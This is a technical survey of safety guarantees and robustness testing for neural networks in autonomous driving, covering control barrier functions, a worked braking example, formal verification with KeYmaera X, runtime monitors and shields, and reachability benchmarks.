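# Control-theoretic safety guarantees and empirical robustness testing for neural networks in autonomous driving

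## Neural networks in a driving system, and three kinds of safety claim

An automated car is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. Much of that software now consists of neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Engineers fit these parameters to examples of driving instead of writing out rules. Nobody can tell from the parameters what the car will do, so researchers assess its safety in other ways. Some prove theorems about the car's motion. Others test it in simulated traffic to estimate how often it fails, or search for inputs that cause errors in its networks. They use words such as "safe", "robust" and "verified" to mean different things. They call the car under assessment the ego car, to distinguish it from the surrounding traffic.

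### What the networks do

In the older, modular design, information passes through four steps. Perception turns camera images and the echoes of radar and lidar (ranging by laser) into a description of the scene: lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and their distances. Prediction estimates where the other vehicles and the pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed for the ego car, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Any of these steps can be a neural network. In their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) say that this design gives each part a clear objective and lets engineers trace failures. They criticize how the parts fit together, because a team may tune a perception network for a detection score that is only weakly related to planning, and a prediction network may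 produce futures that the planner cannot use.

The alternative is an end-to-end system, which developers train as a whole on the final driving output. ALVINN, an early network, mapped images of the road to steering commands, and PilotNet, trained on human demonstrations, later did the same on real roads. Recent systems keep considerable internal structure. UniAD, for example, has stages for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, but its designers organised them all around planning. Guan and colleagues therefore define "end-to-end" by the training objective, regardless of any intermediate steps.

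Most research systems now output a trajectory, a short sequence of future positions, and leave a separate controller to follow it. This matters for safety because software can check a trajectory against obstacles and road edges before the car follows it. A steering command is harder to check because its effect depends on the car's speed and response. Joint training can also make it hard for engineers to tell which part of a unified system caused a failure.

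### State, control and the closed loop

The following simple example applies throughout. The ego car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 50 m ahead. Its maximum deceleration is 6 m/s², which is an assumption about the brakes, tyres and road surface. It must stay at least 5 m from the obstacle.

Control engineers describe such a situation by its state, the list of numbers that one needs to work out what happens next. Two are enough here: the gap d to the obstacle and the speed v. The control input u is the quantity that the software chooses, in this case the acceleration, which cannot go below −6 m/s². The dynamics are the equations for the state's rate of change. While the car is moving forwards they are

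ḋ = −v and v̇ = u,

where the dot stands for change per unit of time. In words, the gap shrinks at the speed of the car, and the speed changes as the software commands. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs*, write the general form as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the whole state, f(x) is the part of the motion that happens whatever the software does, and g(x)u is the part that it can influence.

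A moving car operates in a closed loop. The state determines what the camera records, the networks turn the image into a control input, and the input changes the state, which determines the next image. In an open-loop test, developers feed the network a recording from a human-driven car and compare the network's planned path with the path the driver took. The plan does not affect the recording, so if the network plans to brake too late, the next image still shows the comfortable gap that the driver kept.

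Open-loop scores are popular because they are easy to compute and repeatable, but they are a poor guide to driving. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used published results for seven planners to compare path error, the average distance between planned and recorded paths, with driving scores from CARLA, an open-source simulator. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving. With only seven planners, that figure is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.43), so it doesn't show a link, but it doesn't rule one out either. UniAD had the smallest path error of the seven, 0.73 m, but the second-worst driving score, 37.72 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had a larger error, 0.92 m, but scored 65.89.

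Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveE2E*, found a similar reversal after training the planners on simulated copies of real intersections in Beijing. VAD, a planner that represents the scene as vectors, came closer to the recorded path than UniAD (0.89 m against 1.08 m) but succeeded in fewer closed-loop runs (35% against 47%). The planner with by far the largest open-loop error, 8.36 m, also drove worst, succeeding in 1% of runs. In this study, open-loop error could identify a very poor planner but could not rank the competent ones.

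Part of the explanation is that most planners learn by imitating human or expert drivers. Good drivers seldom get into trouble, so the training data contain few examples of recovering from it. A small mistake takes the car into a state that is rare in the data, where further mistakes are more likely and larger. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists accumulating errors, interaction with other road users and recovery among the things open-loop tests cannot measure, and treats open-loop scores only as auxiliary indicators.

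Better open-loop measures narrow the gap. NAVSIM, a benchmark built on real sensor recordings, scores planners by multiplying a collision term, a term for staying on the drivable area, and a weighted average of time to collision, comfort and progress. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and closed-loop driving across eight planners. The correlation for the collision term alone was only 0.45, partly because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in the closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, since they also say that the test protocol behind these figures reports slow driving separately from the driving score.

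A closed-loop score is not a safety claim either. The CARLA driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.60 for hitting another vehicle. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle therefore scores 60, the same as a car that stops without incident after 60% of the route. In *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, two planners scored within 0.02 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, one by driving more aggressively and the other by committing proportionally fewer infractions. The term "closed-loop" also covers different set-ups. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the ego car's actions changed its camera images, but the other vehicles followed their recorded paths and did not react to it.

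### Three claims

**Invariance.** Let h be a function of the state that is zero or positive exactly when the state counts as safe. The claim is

for all x(t₀) with h(x(t₀)) ≥ 0, and for all t ≥ t₀: h(x(t)) ≥ 0.

In other words, a car that starts in any safe state remains in the safe set at every later time, with no probability involved. For the car and the obstacle, the safe set must exclude every state with a gap below 5 m, and h may depend on speed as well as the gap. Xiao and colleagues also give a version for controlled systems, where some permitted control keeps the state inside the set. That version alone guarantees only that safe driving is possible. To keep the car in the set, the software must actually choose such a control, which it can do by enforcing a barrier condition, a limit on how fast h may fall.

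**Failure probability.** Here one starts with a distribution P₀ over traffic situations, covering such things as weather, the positions of other vehicles and the habits of their drivers. A situation X drawn from it plays out in simulation, and a safety measure s(X) records how close the run came to disaster. The claim is

P₀(s(X) ≤ γ) ≤ p.

This means that when situations occur as often as they do in P₀, the probability that the safety measure falls to the threshold γ or below is at most p. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) uses the smallest time to collision during a run as its safety measure. In the example, time to collision starts at 2.5 s, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. One could also use the smallest gap, with γ at 5 m, and vary the initial speed, the distance at which the obstacle comes into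 view and the grip of the road between runs. The claim doesn't require every situation to be safe; some may end in a crash if their combined probability is low enough. Because simulations cover only a sample of situations, the bound holds with a stated confidence, not with certainty.

**Perturbation robustness.** This claim concerns a network and one of its inputs. Let z be a camera image, y its correct label and N the network. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, define local robustness in a form equivalent to

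for all z′ with ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ε: N(z′) = y.

The formula means that the network's output is still correct for every image that differs from z by no more than ε. Which images this covers depends on how we measure the difference. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard image of a red traffic light that a network labels green after a single pixel is changed. That image is within a very small ε of the original if ε limits the number of altered pixels, but it may be well outside if ε limits how far any one pixel may shift in colour. In the running example, z would be the camera's view of the obstacle at 50 m and y would be the label "obstacle". The formula does not include speed or braking.

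The claims also differ in what evidence refutes them. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) uses the term falsification for the search for one set of disturbances under which a system violates its requirement. One such case within the stated conditions refutes an invariance claim or a robustness claim, but a failure-probability claim is refuted only if the probability of failure exceeds p.

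### Why none implies another

Even if the perception network is proved to label the obstacle correctly under every small change to the image, the car will still hit the obstacle if its planner waits until the gap is 6 m before braking. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran, Xiang and Johnson, 2020) makes the same distinction between verifying a network and verifying the system it controls. The first checks properties of the network's outputs. The second checks properties of the physical system, and depends on the physical dynamics as well as on the network.

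The reverse inference also fails. A car that measures the gap by radar can provably keep its 5 m while its camera network mistakes red lights for green, because h does not depend on traffic lights. When the camera does feed the driving decisions, perturbing its images can greatly impair driving. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disturbed only the camera images of two end-to-end systems in closed-loop simulation, and driving scores fell by up to 99%. The test used a single route of 1,130 m, so it does not show how often such drops occur. They add that most earlier work had attacked one module in isolation, which does not show how the whole car would have behaved.

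A low failure probability does not imply invariance, since a car that fails once in a million runs may do so from a safe start. Invariance alone does not imply a low failure probability, but the probability of h dropping below zero is zero if every situation in the distribution also starts inside the safe set, the simulated car obeys the dynamics used in the proof, and h is itself the safety measure. Real traffic breaks the first of these conditions whenever another driver cuts in so closely that the ego car is outside its safe set before it can respond, so the car may crash often even though the theorem is true.

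Claims about failure probability and claims about robustness differ the most. An image that an attacker has altered pixel by pixel will almost never arise by chance in ordinary traffic, so a car can have a very low estimated failure rate even if such an image makes its network fail. Conversely, a robustness proof for a thousand test images covers only the neighbourhoods of those images, not a foggy morning that resembles none of them or a truck that hits the ego car from behind.

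### Who makes which claim

Invariance is studied mostly by control theorists and by formal-methods researchers, computer scientists who prove properties of programs. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) sorts 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 into eight families of method, including barrier functions. It excludes work on cybersecurity because it reviews safe rather than secure machine learning. This exclusion suggests that the research communities are somewhat separate, since perturbation robustness was developed largely by machine-learning security researchers. They still overlap, as when Kwiatkowska and Zhang apply formal verification to the same perturbations that attackers look for.

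Researchers in simulation and statistics estimate failure probabilities, and some of them doubt that proof is the right goal for a car in traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that no driving policy can be safe in all situations, because other drivers can always cause a crash, and that nobody can say in general what "correct" driving is. They give the example of a car that runs a red light, harming no one, to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. A control theorist can reply that an invariance proof needs only one function h and a stated assumption about other road users, not a general definition of correct driving. This is true, but the resulting theorem is much narrower than "the car drives safely".

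Network size also limits which methods developers can use. Corso and colleagues note that analysts can formally verify properties of small networks from their weights, but networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large for this and have to be tested as black boxes, using only their inputs and outputs. A single car can contain both small and large networks, so developers use more than one approach. For instance, they can prove a bound for a small braking controller, estimate the failure rate of the whole car in simulation, and attack the camera network separately.

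## The case for proof: keeping the car inside a safe set

A test run starts from one state and ends after a limited time. A car approaching an obstacle can have any speed and any gap within some range, so it has infinitely many possible starting states, and nearly all of them remain untested however many runs a developer does. This hardly matters for a simple mechanical brake, because a brake that works at 20 m/s and at 21 m/s will also work at 20.5 m/s. Developers can't assume this of a neural network, because its output can change sharply between two inputs that both gave good results.

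Supporters of proof argue that only a theorem can establish safety in states that testing has not tried. A single proof can cover every state in the safe set and all later times, however long the trip lasts. If it leaves the car's length, braking power and reaction time as symbols, it holds for all their values. It also does not rely on probabilities, which is an advantage because the worst cases, such as a car ahead braking as hard as it can, are rare in traffic and often rarer in simulation. However, the proof requires equations for the car and its surroundings, and the theorem holds only for a car that obeys them.

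### From Nagumo's condition to the safety filter

To leave the safe set, a car has to take h from a positive value to a negative one. Since h changes continuously, it must pass through zero on the way. If h never decreases at a moment when it equals zero, the car cannot get out. The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo published the general theorem in 1942. For a smooth h whose slope is not zero on the boundary, and for dynamics that fix a unique future from each state, the set h(x) ≥ 0 is forward invariant exactly when

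ḣ(x) ≥ 0 at every x with h(x) = 0.

Checking the instantaneous direction of motion at the edge of the set is therefore enough to show that the car stays inside it at all future times. This doesn't require solving the equations of motion or following any trajectory.

For a car under software control, the condition becomes a rule for choosing u: at the edge, pick a control that stops h from falling. A controller that followed only this rule could drive normally until h reached zero and then brake fully at that instant, which is uncomfortable and leaves no time for the brakes to respond. A control barrier function (CBF) spreads the restriction over the whole safe set. Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, give the condition as

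ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a class K function, meaning one that increases with h and is zero when h is zero. Deep inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge the right-hand side is zero, which gives back Nagumo's condition. The usual choice is α(h) = γh, with γ a positive constant measured in 1/s. Then h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−γt), a quantity that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The function h counts as a CBF if every state in the safe set has at least one permitted control that satisfies the condition.

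A safety filter applies the condition while the car is driving. The planner or a neural network proposes a control u_d, and at each step the filter solves

minimise ½(u − u_d)² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γh(x).

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation with a squared objective and linear constraints. The constraint is linear because u appears in the dynamics ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u only multiplied by g(x). Computers solve programs this small very quickly. If the proposed control satisfies the constraint, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest control that does.

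The proof doesn't depend on how u_d was produced, so the filter can take u_d from a planner with a billion weights without anyone having to analyse the planner. This is probably the best practical argument for barrier functions, because most networks in this field are too large to verify. Researchers can also build the condition into a network, as Xiao and colleagues do for neural ODEs, which are networks that output the rate of change of a state.

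### Why distance alone is not enough

The obvious barrier for the running example is the gap in excess of 5 m, h = d − 5. Its derivative, ḣ = −v, does not contain the acceleration u. The CBF condition is therefore v ≤ γ(d − 5), and the software's choice of u at a given moment cannot change whether the condition holds at that moment. The control first appears in the second derivative, ḧ = −u, so control engineers say that h has relative degree 2. Most mechanical systems have the same difficulty, because their safety depends on position while their motors and brakes change acceleration.

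One remedy is a high-order barrier, which applies the same idea twice. Moon and colleagues define a second function h₂ = ḣ + α(h) and require that it, too, satisfies a barrier condition, ḣ₂ ≥ −α₂(h₂), with a second class K function α₂. If both class K functions are linear, with constants γ₁ and γ₂, the result is an exponential CBF:

ḧ + (γ₁ + γ₂)ḣ + γ₁γ₂h ≥ 0.

For the car, this becomes u ≤ γ₁γ₂(d − 5) − (γ₁ + γ₂)v, which does restrict the acceleration. The protected set is smaller than before because the car must now start with both h ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0, which means a gap of at least 5 m and a speed of at most γ₁(d − 5). Some reduction is unavoidable because no controller can keep a car safe if it is doing 20 m/s at a gap of 6 m, even though that gap satisfies d ≥ 5.

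Moon and colleagues place no limit on the control in their worked examples, in which an object must stay clear of a wall. Real brakes do have a limit. At the edge of the protected set, where v = γ₁(d − 5), the car needs a deceleration of γ₁v. With γ₁ = 1 per second, a car at 20 m/s can be as close as 25 m and would then have to brake at 20 m/s², more than three times what its brakes can deliver. Lowering γ₁ to 0.3 reduces the requirement to 6 m/s², but a car at 20 m/s then needs a gap of at least 71.7 m to be in the set. The car in the example starts at 50 m, so the guarantee would not cover it. The exponential barrier is easy to construct, but it does not account for stopping distance growing with the square of speed.

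### The braking example solved

A better barrier includes the stopping distance from the outset:

h = d − 5 − v²/(2·6).

The last term is the car's stopping distance at its full deceleration of 6 m/s², so h is the distance that would be left beyond the required 5 m if the car braked fully from now on. Whenever h is zero or more, the gap is at least 5 m. At the start, with d = 50 m and v = 20 m/s, the stopping distance is 33.3 m and h = 11.7 m.

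Differentiating gives ḣ = −v − vu/6. The control now appears after one differentiation, as long as the car is moving. With γ = 1 per second, the condition ḣ ≥ −h rearranges to

u ≤ −6 + 6h/v.

At the start, the right-hand side is −2.5, so the filter requires a deceleration of at least 2.5 m/s². It overrides the planner if the planner proposes to hold the speed, but does nothing if the planner proposes to brake at 3 m/s². At 20 m/s, h reaches 0 at a gap of 38.3 m, where the filter requires the full 6 m/s². The table shows the deceleration required at each gap for two values of γ if the car is still travelling at 20 m/s when it gets there.

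| Gap (m) | h (m) | Braking required, γ = 1 (m/s²) | Braking required, γ = 2 (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.3 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50.0 | 11.7 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 45.0 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 40.0 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 38.3 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

A larger γ lets the car brake later and more abruptly. Either value is safe, so the designer can choose between them based on comfort and how much to interfere with the planner.

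Because h is never negative inside the safe set, the required deceleration never exceeds 6 m/s² there, so the filter always has a solution, which the exponential barrier did not guarantee. If the planned speed stays at 20 m/s from the starting state, the filter with γ = 1 increases the braking from 2.5 m/s² to a peak of about 5.4 m/s² after about three seconds. The car then slowly approaches the 5 m mark without crossing it.

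At the edge of the set, where h = 0, full braking only just keeps h at zero, which leaves no margin. The definition by Moon and colleagues requires a control that does strictly better than the minimum, so full braking does not meet it there. The calculation still works for the stated brakes, but a designer who doubts the figure of 6 m/s² would use a lower one in h.

The guarantee also lapses if another vehicle cuts in too closely. If one stops 35 m ahead, h = −3.3 m and the filter requires braking at 7 m/s², which the car cannot deliver. Braking at 6 m/s², the car would stop 1.7 m short of the obstacle, violating the 5 m requirement but avoiding a crash. Moon and colleagues design for such cases with two layers of safety, a primary one that the system should satisfy and a failsafe one that it must still satisfy after the first has failed. A single constraint covers both and acts like a spring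 that stiffens as the object nears the inner limit. Even ordinary barrier functions allow some recovery. In one simulation by Moon and colleagues, an object that starts 1 m too close to a wall moves back towards the safe distance, with the error shrinking exponentially. But the software in that simulation sets the object's velocity directly and without limit, which is impossible in a car.

### A theorem about two cars

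In the running example, the obstacle stays put and the software adjusts the brakes at every instant. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) drops both simplifications. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks every step. The paper takes its problem from a case-study challenge for the ABZ 2025 conference, in which a neural network drives an ego car on a highway.

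The model has two cars on a single straight lane, each with a position, a speed between zero and a limit V, and an acceleration. In each pass through a loop, the other car takes on any acceleration within its physical limits. The ego car's controller then either chooses an acceleration or, if it last acted less than T seconds ago, does nothing. Both cars then move according to the equations of motion until the controller is due again or one of them stops or reaches the speed limit. The loop repeats any number of times, and the other car may change its acceleration as often as its driver wants. A system that combines separate decisions with continuous motion in this way is called a hybrid system. Differential dynamic logic, the language of KeYmaera X, has formulas that mean "after every possible run of this program, the following is true".

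Let x_e and v_e be the position and speed of the ego car, and x_o and v_o those of the car ahead. The two positions must stay at least a car's length L apart. The other car can brake at up to B. The ego car can always brake at b or more, where b may be smaller than B. With both written as positive numbers, the stopping-distance condition is

x_e + v_e²/(2b) + L < x_o + v_o²/(2B).

The left side is where the ego car would stop under its weakest guaranteed braking, plus a car's length. The right side is where the car ahead would stop under its strongest braking. With a stationary car ahead, L = 5 m and b = 6 m/s², the condition is the same as h > 0 in the running example. It also resembles the following-distance rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules.

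The reaction time T adds a correction. If the controller picks an acceleration a now, it may be unable to change it for T seconds, during which the car covers extra ground and may gain speed. The left side then grows by

(1 + a/b)(v_eT + aT²/2).

Simpler tests cover a car that is already braking at b or harder, and one that will stop before T has passed. Suppose T is half a second in the running example. Holding 20 m/s adds 10 m to the required gap, so the car may do so only if the gap exceeds 48.3 m. Accelerating at 3 m/s² adds 15.6 m, so the gap must exceed 53.9 m. At 50 m, the car may keep its speed for another half second but may not accelerate at 3 m/s². If the chosen acceleration fails the test, the model's controller replaces it with braking at b or harder.

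The theorem is that a car starting in a state that satisfies the stopping-distance condition never comes closer than L to the car ahead, however long it drives and whatever positive values the constants have. A second part covers the case where the other car is behind the ego car. The fallback is then to accelerate, and Prebet and colleagues reuse the first argument by describing the road in a reference frame moving at the speed limit, where accelerating looks like slowing down.

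KeYmaera X checked the two main proofs in about 15 and 16 seconds. These times do not include finding the invariants, the conditions that hold each time round the loop. Provers still vary in how much help they need. According to the abstracts in EasyChair's *ARCH26*, the theorem-proving category of the 2026 ARCH verification competition has three modes: fully automatic proof, proof from hints, and checking a scripted proof.

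### Applying the theorem to a neural network

So far the theorem covers a controller written as formulas. The network in the challenge has three outputs, for braking, idling and accelerating, and the car takes the action with the highest value. To connect the theorem to this network, Prebet and colleagues used ModelPlex, a method that derives a formula, called the monitor, from the proved model. Software can evaluate the monitor for any state and action. In the simplified monitor for a car following another, braking always passes, idling passes if there is room for the distance covered in T seconds, and accelerating passes only with the larger margin.

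Software can evaluate the monitor while the car drives. When an action fails, VeriPhy brakes instead. Justified Speculative Control acts as a shield, taking the action that the network rates highest among those that pass. Both treat the network as a black box. The monitor can also be used before the car drives. The program NCubeV searches the safe set for any state in which the network picks an action that fails. If there is none, the theorem applies to the network without monitoring during driving.

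The trained networks supplied with the challenge had a "brake" action that, in the highway-env simulator, lowered the car's target speed instead of applying the brakes. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by lowering its target to 15 m/s and speeding up. The theorem did not apply to such a car, so Prebet and colleagues first changed the simulator's settings to match the written specification and trained a new network, with two layers of 256 neurons.

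They ran it 1,000 times in each of two kinds of traffic, starting every run from a state inside the safe set. In the default traffic, the car ahead follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that physicists developed to study congestion. In the second kind, the car ahead makes an emergency stop and the ego car has only its minimum guaranteed braking. The results for default traffic come from slides from a talk by Prebet and colleagues. Reward is the simulator's score for good driving.

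| | Network alone | With VeriPhy | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default traffic: reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Default traffic: runs with a crash | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency braking: reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |
| Emergency braking: runs with a crash | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

The network completed 1,000 default test runs without a crash, but NCubeV found 14,917 regions of the state space where the network chose an action that failed the monitor. Prebet and colleagues started simulations from these regions and recorded 538 crashes in default traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking, and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. This is good evidence for the argument from untried states, since the test runs had revealed none of these failures.

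Their explanation is that the Intelligent Driver Model rarely brakes hard, so hard braking was rare in training and the network did not learn to allow for it. The simulator also always gave the ego car its full braking power during training, although the specification allows less.

They then tried to fix the problem through training. In the second attempt, 80% of training runs began inside the safe set, and in each control round a car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop. They also shrank the network to two layers of 16 neurons, because verification time grows exponentially with network size. The new network had no crashes in 1,000 emergency-braking runs, but it too failed verification. NCubeV returned 11,059 regions after 1.9 hours, and simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in default traffic and 8,713 with emergency braking. These figures count crashes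 from starting points the verifier had identified, not crashes per kilometre, and the second analysis covered up to five cars instead of two, so they do not show that the second network was worse than the first.

Prebet and colleagues proved the safety of a network combined with a monitor or shield, but neither network has a safety proof of its own. In default traffic, the shield kept all of the network's reward, while VeriPhy lost about 5%. The theorem predicts zero crashes for supervised runs that start inside the safe set, so the zero crash rates under supervision mainly confirm that the software does what its designers intended.

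Prebet and colleagues had to adjust the shield even for that confirmation, because the simulator did not behave like the model. The simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range, which would have switched the shield off, so they altered the shield's speed limits. They also dropped most of the full shield's check that the surroundings move as the model predicts, because it would have failed too often.

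The oddest discrepancy was that the second network's car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which the theorem rules out. This happened in 181 of the default simulations and 40 of the emergency-braking ones. These crashes came from numerical error, because the simulator advances in short steps and simplifies the motion within each one. They disappeared with finer steps, but in almost all of these cases the crash that the network itself had caused remained.

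Prebet and colleagues call this a gap between model and simulation, by analogy with the known gap between simulation and the real world. They conclude that highway-env, as it stands, is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers. They could attribute the mismatch to the simulator because the challenge had a written specification, but they admit that in other projects it may be unclear whether the model or the simulator is wrong. Their work does not compare either the proof or the simulator with a real road.

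### Computing every state the car can reach

To use a barrier function or a loop invariant, someone has to guess a suitable set and then prove that the car stays in it. Reachability analysis avoids the guess by taking a finished controller and a set of starting states and calculating a set that contains every state the car can reach within a given period. If that set never touches the unsafe region, the car is safe for that period.

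The program repeatedly passes the whole set of states through the network, layer by layer, to get bounds on the control, then applies the dynamics to all those states and controls together, up to the moment when the network next acts. For example, suppose a car's gap is between 49 and 51 m, its speed is between 19.5 and 20.5 m/s, and the network's output over this whole set is between −5.2 and −4.8 m/s². If the car holds that output for one second, its speed will be between 14.3 and 15.7 m/s and its gap between 30.9 and 34.1 m. These ranges become the input for the next round.

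The box contains every state that the car can reach, but also some that it can't. For example, a car still travelling at 15.7 m/s after one second must have started fast, so its gap is at most 32.9 m, but the box allows gaps up to 34.1 m. The program carries these impossible states into the next round, where they lead to more impossible states. After many rounds the set can become so large that it touches the unsafe region even though the car never would, and the result is then "unknown". Much of the research is about finding shapes that fit more tightly than boxes. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved edges. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models, which are polynomials with a bound on their error. Another remedy is to cut the starting set into pieces and analyse each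 one separately, which takes more computing time.

The ARCH competition compares such tools every year on common hardware. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest results for neural controllers, covering four tools and 12 benchmarks, three of which involve driving or something close to it.

In the first benchmark, an ego car travelling at about 30 m/s is 79 to 100 m behind a car travelling at about 32 m/s when the car in front suddenly slows down. For the next 5 s, the ego car must keep a distance of at least 10 m plus 1.4 seconds' travel. Its controller has five layers of 20 neurons and acts every 0.1 s. In the second, a car that can steer must reach a small target region within 10 s. In the third, a robot that moves in the same way must go around a square obstacle and reach a goal after 6 s. This last task has two controllers of the same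 size, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and one trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points. The table gives each tool's proof time in seconds; a dash means that the report lists no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a slowing car | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Steering to a target | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Avoiding an obstacle, set-based training | 2.3 | 22.5 | 32.6 | 7.6 |
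| Avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 411.6 | 134.9 | – | – |

Car-following has become an easy problem for these tools. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists a time of 26.8 s for a fifth tool, NNV, in the previous year's competition. The fastest time in the table belongs to immrax, but immrax models the network as adjusting the control continuously instead of every tenth of a second. This makes it a different system, which can change the result. On a pendulum benchmark, the three other tools proved the controller safe, while immrax found a violation.

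The obstacle task is the most informative of the three. Both controllers have two layers of 64 neurons and both avoid the obstacle, but CORA took about 180 times as long to prove this for the controller with ordinary training. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces for that controller and only 25 for the other. The difficulty of proving a network safe therefore depends on its training as well as its size, and developers can train a network to make the proof easier.

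The proofs, however, hold only for narrow starting conditions and short periods. In the steering benchmark, the car starts within a square with 5 cm sides, and its starting speed varies by only 0.01 m/s. The proofs cover 5 to 10 s, whereas the theorem about two cars has no time limit. Reachability can give a guarantee with no time limit if the final set fits inside the starting set, because the same argument then repeats indefinitely, but these benchmarks do not require that.

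On harder problems, these methods can be slow or fail. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes and JuliaReach returned no answer. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, where the network acts 50 times a second, CORA succeeded only with the starting set shrunk to 40% of its width in each dimension. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps contribute to the difficulty, because every pass through the network adds some error.

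They also point out that every controller in the 2025 competition had at most five hidden layers, a thousand neurons and 12 inputs, and the 2026 competition used the same benchmarks. A network that drives from camera images is far larger. For a car with such a network, a filter or monitor is the more realistic route to a proof because it checks only the network's output command, though it still needs values for the gap and the speed.

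## Guarantees for learned dynamics and learned barriers

In the barrier proofs so far, a person wrote both the equations of motion and the function h, and the neural network only proposed commands. Often nobody has a good formula for one of these, so researchers train a network to supply it, and the proof has to cover that network as well.

### Constraining the weights of a neural ODE

A neural ODE outputs the rate of change of a state, ẋ = f_θ(x), where θ are the network's weights. A numerical solver adds up these rates to produce a path x(t). Ordinary training makes the path resemble the training data but doesn't guarantee that it avoids forbidden regions. Xiao and colleagues ensure that the path satisfies an output specification, a condition h(x) ≥ 0, at all times. The condition can express collision avoidance, a physical law or a robot's joint limits.

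Their method, invariance propagation, turns this condition on the output into a condition on something that software can adjust. The simplest choice is the last layer, which is usually linear. Let θ now be the last-layer weights that the software may change, z(x) the values of the neurons they multiply, and r(x) the contribution of all the other weights. Then ẋ = θz(x) + r(x), and the barrier condition becomes

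∇h(x)·(θz(x) + r(x)) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0,

where ∇h is the gradient of h. At any moment the software knows x, so everything in this inequality except θ is a number, and the inequality is linear in the weights. At each time step, the software solves

minimise ‖θ − θ†‖² subject to that inequality,

where θ† are the trained weights. This is the safety filter again, except that it makes the smallest possible change to the weights instead of to the command. The adjustable weights must be able to influence every component of the output. If h depends on a car's sideways position and the weights affect only its forward motion, no adjustment will help.

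Weights in a hidden layer are harder to constrain because their effect passes through an activation function such as tanh, an S-shaped curve. The barrier condition then contains terms like tanh(θx), and the optimisation is no longer a quadratic program. Xiao and colleagues get round this by giving the weights an equation of motion of their own,

θ̇ = Aθ + Bw,

where w is a new input that the software chooses. They call this the auxiliary linear system. With the simplest choice of A and B, w is just the speed at which the weights change.

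Now let ψ₁ = ḣ + α₁(h). The path is safe while ψ₁ ≥ 0, but ψ₁ is nonlinear in θ. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

ψ̇₁ = (∂ψ₁/∂x)ẋ + (∂ψ₁/∂θ)θ̇,

which contains θ̇, and therefore w, only multiplied by quantities that the software can compute. A second barrier condition, ψ̇₁ + α₂(ψ₁) ≥ 0, is thus linear in w, and the quadratic program returns. The high-order barrier for the braking car used the same device to reach an acceleration that did not appear in the first derivative. As there, the path must start with both h ≥ 0 and ψ₁ ≥ 0. Additional constraints pull each weight back towards its trained value, but they are soft, so they give way whenever they conflict with safety.

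Some networks also take an outside input I, such as a lidar reading. If the network has the form ẋ = f_θ(x) + g_θ(x)I, the barrier condition is linear in I, and the software can adjust the input instead of the weights. The network then receives a slightly altered sensor reading that leads to a safe output.

A poor choice of the functions α₁ and α₂ makes the path swing far around an obstacle, and choosing them by hand is difficult when there are many specifications. Xiao and colleagues therefore learn them by gradient descent through a differentiable quadratic program. They train the network and the quadratic program together when the software adjusts the input. Training both at once is difficult when it adjusts the weights, so they first train the network as usual to obtain θ†, then train the α functions to keep the adjusted weights close to θ†.

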